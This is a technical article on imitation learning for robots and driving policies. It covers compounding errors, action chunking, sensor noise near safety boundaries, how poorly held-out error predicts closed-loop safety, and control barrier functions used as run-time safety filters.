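*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) likewise found only limited signs of distinct alternatives in standard simulated benchmarks, where regression remained competitive. It also identifies a limit on generative policies, many of which turn random noise into an action through a continuous function. The steepness of that function determines how well they keep the alternatives apart. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and the action changes by at most 10 for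 each unit of noise, an even split between −0.4 and +0.4 puts about 3% of samples in between, and a robot draws many samples.

Route averaging thus does cause failures, but fewer than its reputation suggests, at least in manipulation. People building vehicles that must pass obstacles on one side or the other have more reason to check for it.

### Errors lead to unfamiliar states

At 9 m, policy A's cart is moving at 1.33 m/s, while the expert's cart passes the same point at 1.11 m/s. To stop in the last metre, policy A's cart needs to brake at 0.89 m/s², harder than the expert ever did. If all the demonstrations look like the expert's run, none shows a cart moving this fast this close to the wall, so training has not determined what the policy will do there.

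Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such drift can cost. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ on each step, measured on the states that the expert visits. If errors had no consequences, a run of $T$ steps would contain $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. But a first mistake at step $t$ can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every remaining step is then a mistake too. Adding up the possibilities gives

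$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

so the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. For a run of 137 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the hopeful estimate is 0.14 mistakes per run, and the worst case is more than nine.

The bound usually appears as $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that it is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this way in some problems. They add that if the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most $u$, the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the run's length. In this second bound, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, not the held-out error.

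Bagnell gives the example of a policy that steers a car in a video game. Its held-out error was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting, and a simple linear function was enough to predict the driver's steering. The car still failed three or four times per lap. Training on the same number of examples, but with corrections to the policy's own driving, reduced the failures to nearly zero.

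#### Continuous actions make it worse

Ross and Bagnell's argument counts mistakes, which suits a choice between "left" and "right". A policy that outputs a turn rate almost never matches the expert to the last decimal place, so by this count every step is a mistake and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked what happens when errors are small but never zero. Their assumptions sound favourable:

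- The learner has recordings of the expert. It doesn't know the robot's equations of motion, and it can't try anything out or ask the expert for more.
- The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state.
- The system is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control. After a small push, the deviation shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1.
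- The learned policy is "simple". Its action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any randomness is the same in every state.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that some imitation problems are easy to learn on the expert's data but still lead to large errors when the learned policy controls the system. For any algorithm that produces a simple policy, their specially constructed family of systems includes one on which the policy's closed-loop error over $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on expert data, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 800 for 137 steps. The result rules out any general guarantee that a small imitation error keeps a stable robot near the expert's path, but it is a worst case and doesn't imply that a typical robot behaves this way.

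The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In a simplified one-dimensional version, let $x$ be the robot's deviation from the expert's path and $u$ the policy's correction. The next deviation is $1.2x + u$ in the first system and $-1.2x + u$ in the second. The demonstrations never leave the path, so they are the same for both systems. Near the path, a smooth policy's correction is roughly $u = kx$ for some number $k$, so each step multiplies the deviation by roughly $k + 1.2$ in the first system and $k - 1.2$ in the second. Choosing $k = -1.2$ removes the deviation in one step in the first system but multiplies it by −2.4 at each step in the second. No choice of $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1.2 in absolute value. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2, a deviation of 1 mm grows to about 1.5 m in 40 steps.

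In this sketch, the deviation also grows if the policy does nothing. The full construction avoids this by adding a second dimension, so that each system settles on its own. Doing nothing would then be safe, but it would imitate the expert poorly because the expert acts along the second dimension. Copying the expert there cancels an interaction between the two dimensions, which in one system had kept deviations in the first dimension under control. Without that interaction, deviations in that system grow by 12.5% per step at the setting used in the simulation unless the policy corrects them, and any correction strong enough to stop this growth makes deviations grow in the other system.

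Simchowitz and colleagues then simulated the construction. They trained networks on 8,192 demonstrations and tested them in runs of up to 32 steps. The validation loss of plain behaviour cloning fell during training, while its closed-loop deviation rose. A controller that issued random commands strayed less over time than any of the learned policies, because the system damped the random pushes. The random controller was useless as an imitator, but its commands didn't depend on the robot's deviation, so they couldn't amplify it.

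For systems that are unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, the factor can be $2^T$, which passes 1,000 after ten steps. No algorithm that learns only from expert recordings can avoid this in every case.

The risk of failure depends on both a policy's error and how much the system amplifies it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of failure for robots whose joints follow position commands through a low-level controller. The bound depends on the validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor, which changes with the stiffness and damping of the joints. A policy with a loss of 0.016 and an amplification of 1.5 (a product of 0.024) has a smaller upper bound than one with a loss of 0.010 and an amplification of 4 (a product of 0.040), despite its higher loss.

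#### What avoids the exponential growth

The theorem fails if any of its assumptions fails, and several common techniques break one.

Action chunking is the best understood remedy. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes them all before looking at new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a stable system, with long enough chunks, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the run. As a rough illustration, suppose the policy triples a deviation each time it reacts, and the system shrinks the deviation by 10% per step. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows 2.7-fold per step. If it reacts once every 12 steps, each chunk multiplies the deviation by $3 \times 0.9^{12} \approx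 0.85$, so the deviation shrinks toward zero.

Chunking works only if the robot executes the sequence of actions it predicts. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting a long sequence and using only its first action brought little of the benefit. Chunking also depends on stability, which robot arms often have because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to the commanded position. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking was disastrous.

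Chunking has a drawback for collision avoidance that these theorems leave out. In the simulated manipulation tasks in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), which ran at 50 actions per second, chunks of about 25 actions, or half a second, seemed to work best. In that time, a cart moving at 4 m/s travels 2 m, eight times the expert's clearance from the wall, without reacting to anything new.

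Diffusion policies break the assumption about randomness, since their randomness can depend on the state. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, these policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, and better still with chunking. To explain how randomness can help, the researchers describe a policy that guesses between the two opposite corrections at every step. Half the time it guesses right and the deviation vanishes; otherwise, in the example above, the deviation is multiplied by 2.4. After six steps, 63 runs in 64 are back on the path, and the remaining one has a deviation 191 times its original size. The average deviation has still roughly tripled, and a safety test that takes the worst of 100 runs will probably include one of the bad ones.

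The third way to limit the growth of errors is to use spread-out data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error of even plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the run's length if the demonstrations cover the area around the expert's path densely enough and the expert brings the robot back to the path. Zhang and colleagues obtain such data by adding noise to the robot's movements while recording the expert's commands without the noise.

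Some policies choose each action from a fixed list of values, which introduces a rounding error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the run's length if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

#### How much compounding explains

Policies that choose one action at a time fail very often. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery* (2026), plain behaviour cloning of this kind succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks. Five modified versions succeeded in between 0.8% and 9.8% of runs.

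Park and Levine doubt that compounding errors fully explain why chunking helps. They cite an earlier experiment in which a policy chose one action at a time, based on an observation from several steps before. It had as many chances to make a mistake as an ordinary policy, yet it performed as well as chunking. They propose that human demonstrations are also part of the reason, because a person's next movement depends on what they were already doing and not only on a single observation. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may contribute. But in their own tests, chunking helped even when the expert was a deterministic policy that acted only on the current state, so the demonstrations' dependence on the past can't be the full explanation either.

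An engineer can recognise compounding errors by their timing. The policy's actions match the expert's early in the run, but its errors grow as the robot drifts further from any recorded state, so the policy succeeds on short runs and fails on long ones. If the expert labels the states the policy reached, the policy's error on those states will be well above its held-out error.

### Sensor noise near the boundary

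Let the cart take one reading of its distance from the wall and set its brakes to stop at its usual clearance. It hits the wall whenever the reading is too long by more than that clearance. The table gives the chance of a collision for normally distributed noise:

| Standard deviation of the reading | Clearance of 0.24 m | Clearance of 1.30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.3 m | 21% | 0.0007% |
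| 1.0 m | 40% | 10% |

The two columns have the same noise and differ only in how far the expert stays from the wall. A policy that copies the cautious expert can tolerate a sensor error of 3% of the distance, while one that copies the other expert equally well crashes in a fifth of its runs.

Held-out error is a poor predictor of collisions here. A reading of 10.3 m makes the cart brake at 0.796 m/s² instead of 0.82, which adds only 0.0006 to the squared error but causes a collision. If the held-out recordings contain cleaner readings than the robot gets in use, the held-out error doesn't reflect the extra noise.

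Small errors are particularly likely to cause a collision when the expert's actions come from optimisation. An optimiser that minimises effort under a safety constraint often produces a solution exactly on the safety boundary, because any extra clearance takes more effort. For the cart, the gentlest safe braking rate is 0.80 m/s², which leaves no clearance. A policy whose errors fall equally on both sides of that value hits the wall in half of its runs, however small the errors are.

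Averaging more readings reduces random noise, but a sensor that always reads 0.3 m too long will still cause a crash every time. To find out whether noise is causing the violations, an engineer can repeat the same simulated runs with perfect readings. If the violations disappear, and had mostly occurred where the expert passes closest to the obstacle, the policy needs more clearance or a better sensor.

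### What more data and larger networks can fix

| Cause | More data of the same kind | A larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the unsafe side | Helps if the expert leaves some clearance | Helps if the present one can't fit the expert |
| Rare critical moments | Helps slowly | Helps if the present one can't fit them |
| Two routes averaged | No | No, if the expert really takes both routes from the same state |
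| Unfamiliar states | Little, unless the data spreads around the expert's path | Little |
| Sensor noise near the boundary | No | Only if it can combine several readings |

Even where more data helps, the amount needed can be large. If a policy's typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, reducing the cart's standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.01 takes nine times as many demonstrations. That would lower the collision rate from 25% to about 2%, but braking slightly harder would lower it further without any new demonstrations. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations also provides ten times as many of the rare critical steps, but these remain 1% of the total, so their share of the weight in the loss stays just as small. Recording extra demonstrations near obstacles is more efficient.

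The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues gives an idea of how many more demonstrations a learner needs to offset the growth of errors in unfamiliar states. In one version of their construction, the error on expert data falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the worst-case amplification of that error by about 11.5, so the learner needs roughly 130 times as many demonstrations to compensate. Bagnell reports that no amount of ordinary training data stopped the video-game car from failing several times per lap.

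Park and Levine could test policies with unlimited data because their simulator generates new demonstrations as fast as a network can train on them. Even then, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions did well. In another experiment, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and using networks four times larger didn't remove the difference. Park and Levine have no firm explanation, but they suggest that a policy that overfits may stay closer to a recorded movement and so drift less into states it has never seen.

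## How well held-out error predicts what a robot does

An engineer usually ends up with many trained policies, which differ in their data, network or when training stopped. Trying them all on the robot can take days, while scoring one on held-out demonstrations often takes minutes. Studies of driving and manipulation suggest that engineers can use this score to reject bad policies, but often can't use it to identify the best of the good ones. Most of these studies compare the score with task success, so they are weaker evidence about safety.

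### Early evidence

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks differed in depth, loss function, and amount and type of training data. The expert supplied the throttle and brake. At several points in training, the researchers measured each network's error on recorded drives and had it attempt 25 trips through a town with other traffic.

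The table shows how strongly error and success were correlated in a town and weather the networks had never seen, among the half of the models with the lowest error. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with the lower error drives better. A chance of 50% would be no better than guessing. The conversion assumes that error and success follow a joint normal distribution.

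| Error measure | Held-out recordings | Strength of correlation | Chance of picking the better driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Front camera | 0.39 | 63% |
| MSE | Front camera, with noise added to the driving | 0.54 | 68% |
| MSE | Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 | 78% |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 | 71% |
| Share of predictions off by more than a set fraction of the expert's steering angle | Front camera | 0.64 | 72% |

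The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the car would see if it had turned off course. A network with low error on those images has learned something about steering back on course, a skill that error on ordinary recordings barely measures.

To mimic how an engineer tunes a network, Codevilla and colleagues also varied six design settings one at a time. In each of two towns, they checked whether the version with the lowest error drove best. The version with the lowest MSE was the best driver in 6 of the 12 cases, whereas choosing at random would have found the best driver in nearly five. Choosing by the measure in the last row of the table, with the fraction set to 10%, found it in 10. In the town used for training, a network trained with heavy dropout had half the MSE of one trained without dropout, but it completed 19 of 25 trips while the other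 completed 23. The four-trip gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the network with the lower error drives better.

Two of the networks had similar average errors but drove very differently. One completed most of its trips. The other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its steering contained a large error during a turn, but the error was too brief to have much effect on the average.

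Some changes that improve driving also raise held-out error. If engineers add artificial swerves to the recordings and penalise collisions during training, the network can learn to recover from swerves and to pass parked cars, but it may match ordinary human driving less closely than a network trained by plain behaviour cloning.

Researchers working on robot manipulation ran into the problem when choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training. Cowling cites the robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues (2021), in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

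### Four policy types on a real arm

Cowling's own study tests held-out error directly on a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations:

- ACT predicts a chunk of 100 actions by regression.
- Diffusion Policy generates its actions by removing noise. Cowling trained it once on the full recordings and once on trimmed ones, without the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement.
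- SmolVLA is a small vision–language–action model that starts from pretrained weights.
- π0.5 is a larger pretrained model of the same kind, of which Cowling trained only the part that produces actions.

The comparison covers 82 checkpoints and 930 runs on the arm. Each run started from the same rest pose, with the balls in one of ten layouts, and lasted at most 30 seconds.

#### Within one policy type

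More demonstrations improved both numbers. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 runs after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Imitation error fell by 31 to 40% between 12 and 200 demonstrations, depending on the policy. Lower error therefore went with higher success, but an engineer already knows how many demonstrations each policy had. Cowling calculated how strong the correlation would be if the error carried no other information:

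| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

If a score is useful, lower error should go with higher success among policies trained on the same data, so the correlations in the last column should be negative. All five correlations in that column are compatible with zero. ACT's −0.88 is not strong evidence for held-out error, because the number of demonstrations accounts for the whole correlation.

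Part of the reason is noise in the robot tests. Most checkpoints had only ten runs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate, so small real differences between policies would be hard to predict from any score. But some differences were large. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, even though their imitation errors differed by about 1%.

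#### Between policy types

At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so the policies that copied the demonstrator most closely tended to succeed least often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

The +0.90 rests on only five policies, counting the two versions of Diffusion Policy separately. A random ordering of five would give a value at least that high about once in 24 tries. Cowling also acknowledges that the comparison has a horizon confound. Cowling compared each policy's predictions with the demonstration over the steps the robot executes before it looks again. That is 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. At 30 steps per second, ACT had to predict more than three seconds ahead and Diffusion Policy less than one. Predictions further ahead are less accurate,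 so Diffusion Policy would have had an advantage even if both policies were equally good.

SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only pair of different types with the same horizon. At 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Cowling counts this pair as a further case of inversion, but it is stronger evidence that models with similar errors can perform very differently.

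Differences in how the policies choose movements may also distort the comparison of their errors. ACT tends towards an average of the plausible movements, while the other three policies choose one, which raises their error whenever the demonstrator chose another. ACT still had the highest error in the study, but it also had the highest success rate of the policies trained from scratch.

#### Arms that never start

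In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 96% of runs with untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with trimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5. If the 96% and the 3 successes in 110 come from the same runs, the untrimmed policy moved the arm in about four runs and succeeded in three of them.

Held-out demonstrations cannot contain the failure in which a robot never moves, because the demonstrator always moved. The most similar frames are at the start of an untrimmed recording, before the demonstrator begins. The correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never moves gets a perfect score on them. On the robot, holding still produces another image of an arm at rest, and the policy holds still again.

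Trimming idle time from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, although the policies trained on trimmed data had slightly higher imitation error. The two errors are not strictly comparable because trimming also removed frames from the held-out recordings, but neither indicated that success would improve.

The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. A held-out set recorded under the training conditions can't reveal this kind of weakness either.

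Among runs in which the arm started, SmolVLA's error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Cowling concludes that error is informative once runs in which the arm never starts are excluded. This is plausible, but these SmolVLA policies were trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations could again explain much of the correlation. Cowling doesn't report the correlation in started runs for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations.

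#### Choosing a checkpoint

For the policies that generate actions from noise, validation loss and imitation error moved in opposite directions during training. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its starting value, while the error in its actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes noise, not how good the final action is. It therefore rises when a network that has partly memorised its training actions pulls an unfamiliar demonstration towards them, even though the final action can still fit the situation better than before.

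Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when the error in the actions was up to 41% higher than at the end of the full schedule. For ACT, the two measures agreed because its loss is itself an error in the actions.

Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so the study does not show whether using imitation error to decide when to stop training would work. An earlier community experiment, which Cowling cites, gives some reason to doubt it, because ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

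#### Success without a safety constraint

Cowling measured whether the ball reached the basket but did not record a safety margin. An arm that never moves can't hit anything, so a ranking by worst-case margin might well have put untrimmed Diffusion Policy near the top, in agreement with its low error, even though it was useless at the task. The study is good evidence that a policy with low held-out error can still fail severely, but it doesn't show how well the error predicts collisions.

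### Driving scores and at-fault failures

Driving studies come closer to measuring safety because many of them count collisions. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, into a policy of the same name as the paper and compared it with other driving models. In the closed-loop test, each model drove through 433 scenes in AlpaSim, which renders camera views from reconstructions of real streets.

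Their open-loop score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded moment. NAVSIM checks whether the plan would lead to a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. It should have a better chance of predicting safe driving than a measure of imitation error. An at-fault failure in the table is a scene in which the car caused a collision or left the road.

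| Model | NAVSIM score | Scenes with an at-fault failure | Trained on the simulator's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 142 (33%) | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 124 (29%) | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 196 (45%) | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 60 (14%) | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 30 (7%) | Yes |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 127 (29%) | No |

The model with the best NAVSIM score had almost five times as many at-fault failures as Lao Siji. But the two safest models had trained on scenes from this simulator, though not on the 433 test scenes. Gao and colleagues also used those 433 scenes to choose among versions of their own policy, which probably makes its result look better than it should.

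A fairer comparison leaves those two models out. The other four show no clear relation between the scores. Unmodified openpilot, for example, has the lowest NAVSIM score of the four but the second-fewest at-fault failures, perhaps partly because it tends to slow to a stop. Four models are too few to settle whether a relation exists, and Gao and colleagues decline to calculate a correlation even for all six.

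They also trained a version of their policy for longer on recorded human driving. It had the lowest displacement error of the related variants, meaning its planned positions were on average closest to where the human drove. But it also added 18 at-fault failures, more than any other variant. The change in its overall driving score was too small to distinguish from chance, so this result is a warning sign rather than a precise measurement.

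#### Turns that succeed only on recordings

The same group studied turns in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). On NAVSIM, four leading models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same models drove in simulators, they completed only 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a looser rule. About a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

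Scoring a controller on recorded states underestimates the errors it makes when driving. Inside junctions in AlpaSim, py123d_garage planned a position two seconds ahead that was more than a metre off the human path on 2 to 3% of recorded frames. The figure was 12% when it drove on from states it had reached itself. Small heading errors can be enough to fail a turn. When the car was rotated by 4 degrees at the junction entry, the three models tested failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Each model failed these turns only when the car was rotated to one particular side.

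Closed-loop results can also differ between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Five of the models were each tested in a simulator that their developers had used for training or for reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. An engineer who replaces held-out error with runs in a single simulator may therefore still choose the wrong policy for the real robot.

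Similarly, more accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving in *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that predict how other road users will move by passing their predictions to a separate planner. In some cases, the planner drove as well or better with a model that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the full version.

### Where held-out error does help

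The strongest case for held-out error comes from tests that include very poor policies. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, rebuilt 15 real intersections in the CARLA simulator and trained five driving models on recordings from them. They measured the distance between the planned and recorded positions one and two seconds ahead, then let the models drive:

| Model | Average position error | Success rate |
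|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

The two models with the highest error also have the lowest success rates. Among the other three, error is misleading, because UniAD has the highest error and the highest success rate. The rank correlation over all five models is 0.7 in the expected direction, but it depends heavily on the two worst models, which nobody would have chosen.

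The choice of recordings also affected the result. AD-MLP plans only from the car's own past motion, with no data about the road. That was enough to get a good open-loop score on nuScenes, an older dataset in which most of the driving is fairly straight. Yu and colleagues argue that open-loop tests remain useful if the recorded situations are difficult and varied enough. At the intersections they used, extrapolating past motion failed both on the recordings and in closed loop.

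A broader score can predict driving better than distance from the expert does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores for eight methods with their results in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90, although NAVSIM put some methods in the wrong order. The progress component of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.83, but the collision component had only 0.45. Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so cautious methods lost points. A metric can therefore correlate highly with an overall driving score and still predict safety poorly.

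#### Comparing paths instead of single actions

Another improvement is to compare where the predicted and expert actions would take the robot. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, fed a policy's predicted steering, throttle and brake commands and the expert's commands into a simple model of a car's motion, then measured the distance between the two resulting paths. This error tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the individual commands, though its advantage over steering error alone was smaller. All the correlations were weaker on roads with several lanes, where driving is more complex.

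The result fits the example of the braking cart, in which persistent errors caused most of the collisions. But Codevilla and colleagues tried a cruder version of this idea in 2018, adding up steering errors over several steps and weighting them by speed. They found no improvement over the plain absolute error. The benefit may depend on how well the calculation represents the vehicle's motion. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues also tested the calculation on only one type of policy.

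Cowling cites work by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which error predicted success better when measured only on the critical parts of each demonstration. For collision avoidance, those parts would be the steps closest to an obstacle.

### When to use held-out error as a screen

Held-out error is a usable screen when all of the following conditions hold:

- It measures the actions that the policy outputs, or the path they lead to, over the same length of time for every candidate. The validation loss of a diffusion policy doesn't qualify.
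- The candidates are of the same type, and the engineer scores them on the same recordings. Some of those recordings should show the robot away from the expert's usual path.
- The gap between candidates is large. In DriveE2E, errors of 8.36 and 2.56 metres marked out bad policies, but an error 21% higher than the lowest belonged to the best driver. In the 2018 driving study, even a twofold difference in MSE could point the wrong way.
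- A few closed-loop runs have shown that each candidate starts to move and has no other obvious failure that the demonstrations can't contain.

Under these conditions, an engineer can use the error to discard the worst candidates, find training runs that went wrong and, more tentatively, decide when to stop training. The engineer should then test the remaining candidates in closed loop, even if one has a slightly lower error than the others. For driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts to the car. In AlpaSim and DriveE2E, the other vehicles do not react because they only replay their recorded movements.

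A stricter rule is needed when a policy must satisfy a safety constraint. A large error close to obstacles is a good reason to reject the policy, but a small one is not evidence that the policy will keep its safety margin positive. Xiao and colleagues measured that margin and found almost no relation between it and the error score. Codevilla, Cowling and Yu did not measure it.

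## Writing a constraint down and correcting actions at run time

An engineer can keep the safety margin positive by checking each action just before the robot executes it. The constraint $b(x) \ge 0$ applies to the robot's state, but a controller can only choose actions, so a barrier condition turns the constraint into an inequality on the action. A safety filter then replaces any action that breaks this inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it.

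### From a safety margin to a limit on the action

Take a slow robot that drives straight towards a wall, with a controller that sets its speed $u$ directly. Its barrier condition takes four steps to derive:

1. Choose the margin. Here it can be the distance to the wall, so $b = d$.
2. Write down the dynamics, the equations for how the state changes under an action. Here $\dot d = -u$, where the dot means rate of change.
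3. Differentiate the margin until the action appears. Since $\dot b = -u$, one derivative is enough.
4. Limit how fast the margin may shrink, in proportion to how much of it is left: $\dot b \ge -p\,b$. The positive number $p$ is the gain.

For this robot, the condition becomes $u \le p\,d$. With a gain $p$ of 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away.

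The same steps work for any robot with dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state changes without any action and $g$ describes the action's effect. The condition is then

$$\nabla b(x) \cdot f(x) + \nabla b(x) \cdot g(x)\,u \ \ge\ -p\,b(x)$$

At a given state, everything in this inequality except $u$ is a known number, so the condition is linear in the action, which makes it quick to check and enforce.

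To see why it keeps the robot safe, multiply the margin by $e^{pt}$. The derivative of the product is $e^{pt}(\dot b + p\,b)$, which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never decreases, and

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-pt}$$

A margin that starts positive can approach zero but can't cross it. If the robot starts inside the forbidden region, the same bound rises towards zero, so the condition drives the robot back out.

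*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set exactly when the margin is not falling at the set's boundary. Some later methods required that the margin never fall anywhere, which amounts to a gain of zero. A robot under that rule could never get closer to an obstacle than it already was. A positive gain allows the robot to approach, but more slowly the closer it gets.

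A margin chosen from geometry gives a usable condition only if, at every state, at least one action within the robot's limits satisfies it. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that this can be hard to verify. They instead learn $b$ from an expert's safe demonstrations and require the expert's recorded actions to satisfy the condition. Their method still needs the robot's equations of motion.

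### When the action appears only in the second derivative

In the braking example, the controller sets the cart's braking rate $a$, not its speed $v$. The dynamics are $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -a$. With $b = d$, the first derivative is $\dot b = -v$, which does not contain $a$, so the first-order condition does not constrain $a$.

Most position constraints on robots have this problem. In Xiao and colleagues' example of a wheeled robot and a round obstacle, the first derivative of the margin depends on position, heading and speed, but not on the turn rate and acceleration that the controller sets. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead.

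Their solution is a high-order barrier, which treats the first-order condition as a new margin and applies the same rule to it:

$$\psi_1 = \dot b + p_1 b, \qquad \dot\psi_1 + p_2\,\psi_1 \ge 0$$

For the cart, $\psi_1 = p_1 d - v$ and its derivative is $a - p_1 v$. Substituting these into the second inequality gives

$$a \ \ge\ (p_1 + p_2)\,v - p_1 p_2\,d$$

If the action appeared only in the third derivative, the designer would add another margin and another gain. Xiao and Belta also allow each gain to be replaced by a strictly increasing function that is zero at zero.

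The safety proof applies the exponential argument twice, first to show that the inequality on the action keeps $\psi_1$ at zero or above, and then to show that this keeps $b$ at zero or above. If the cart brakes only as hard as the condition requires, its distance from the wall shrinks towards zero without oscillating. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) describes this behaviour as an overdamped system, with roots $-p_1$ and $-p_2$.

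The proof also requires $\psi_1$ to be non-negative at the start. For the cart, which starts 10 m from the wall and moves towards it at 4 m/s, $p_1$ must therefore be at least $4/10 = 0.4$. In some starting states, such as when the cart is touching the wall and still moving towards it, $\psi_1$ is negative for every choice of gain.

### How the gains make a robot too cautious

With $p_1 = 0.5$, the braking required at the start is $2 - p_2$. The table compares this with the braking required two seconds later on the expert's path, when the cart is 3.64 m from the wall and moving at 2.36 m/s. The expert brakes at a constant 0.82 m/s².

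| $p_2$ | Required at the start | Required two seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 m/s² | 1.45 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 0.8 m/s² | 1.83 m/s² |
| 2 | 0 | 2.26 m/s² |

A low $p_2$ makes the condition take effect early. At the start, the condition requires nearly twice the expert's braking if $p_2 = 0.5$, but no braking yet if $p_2 = 2$. With $p_2 = 1.2$, the expert's action satisfies the condition at the start, but two seconds later the condition requires more than double that braking, even though the expert is on course to stop safely.

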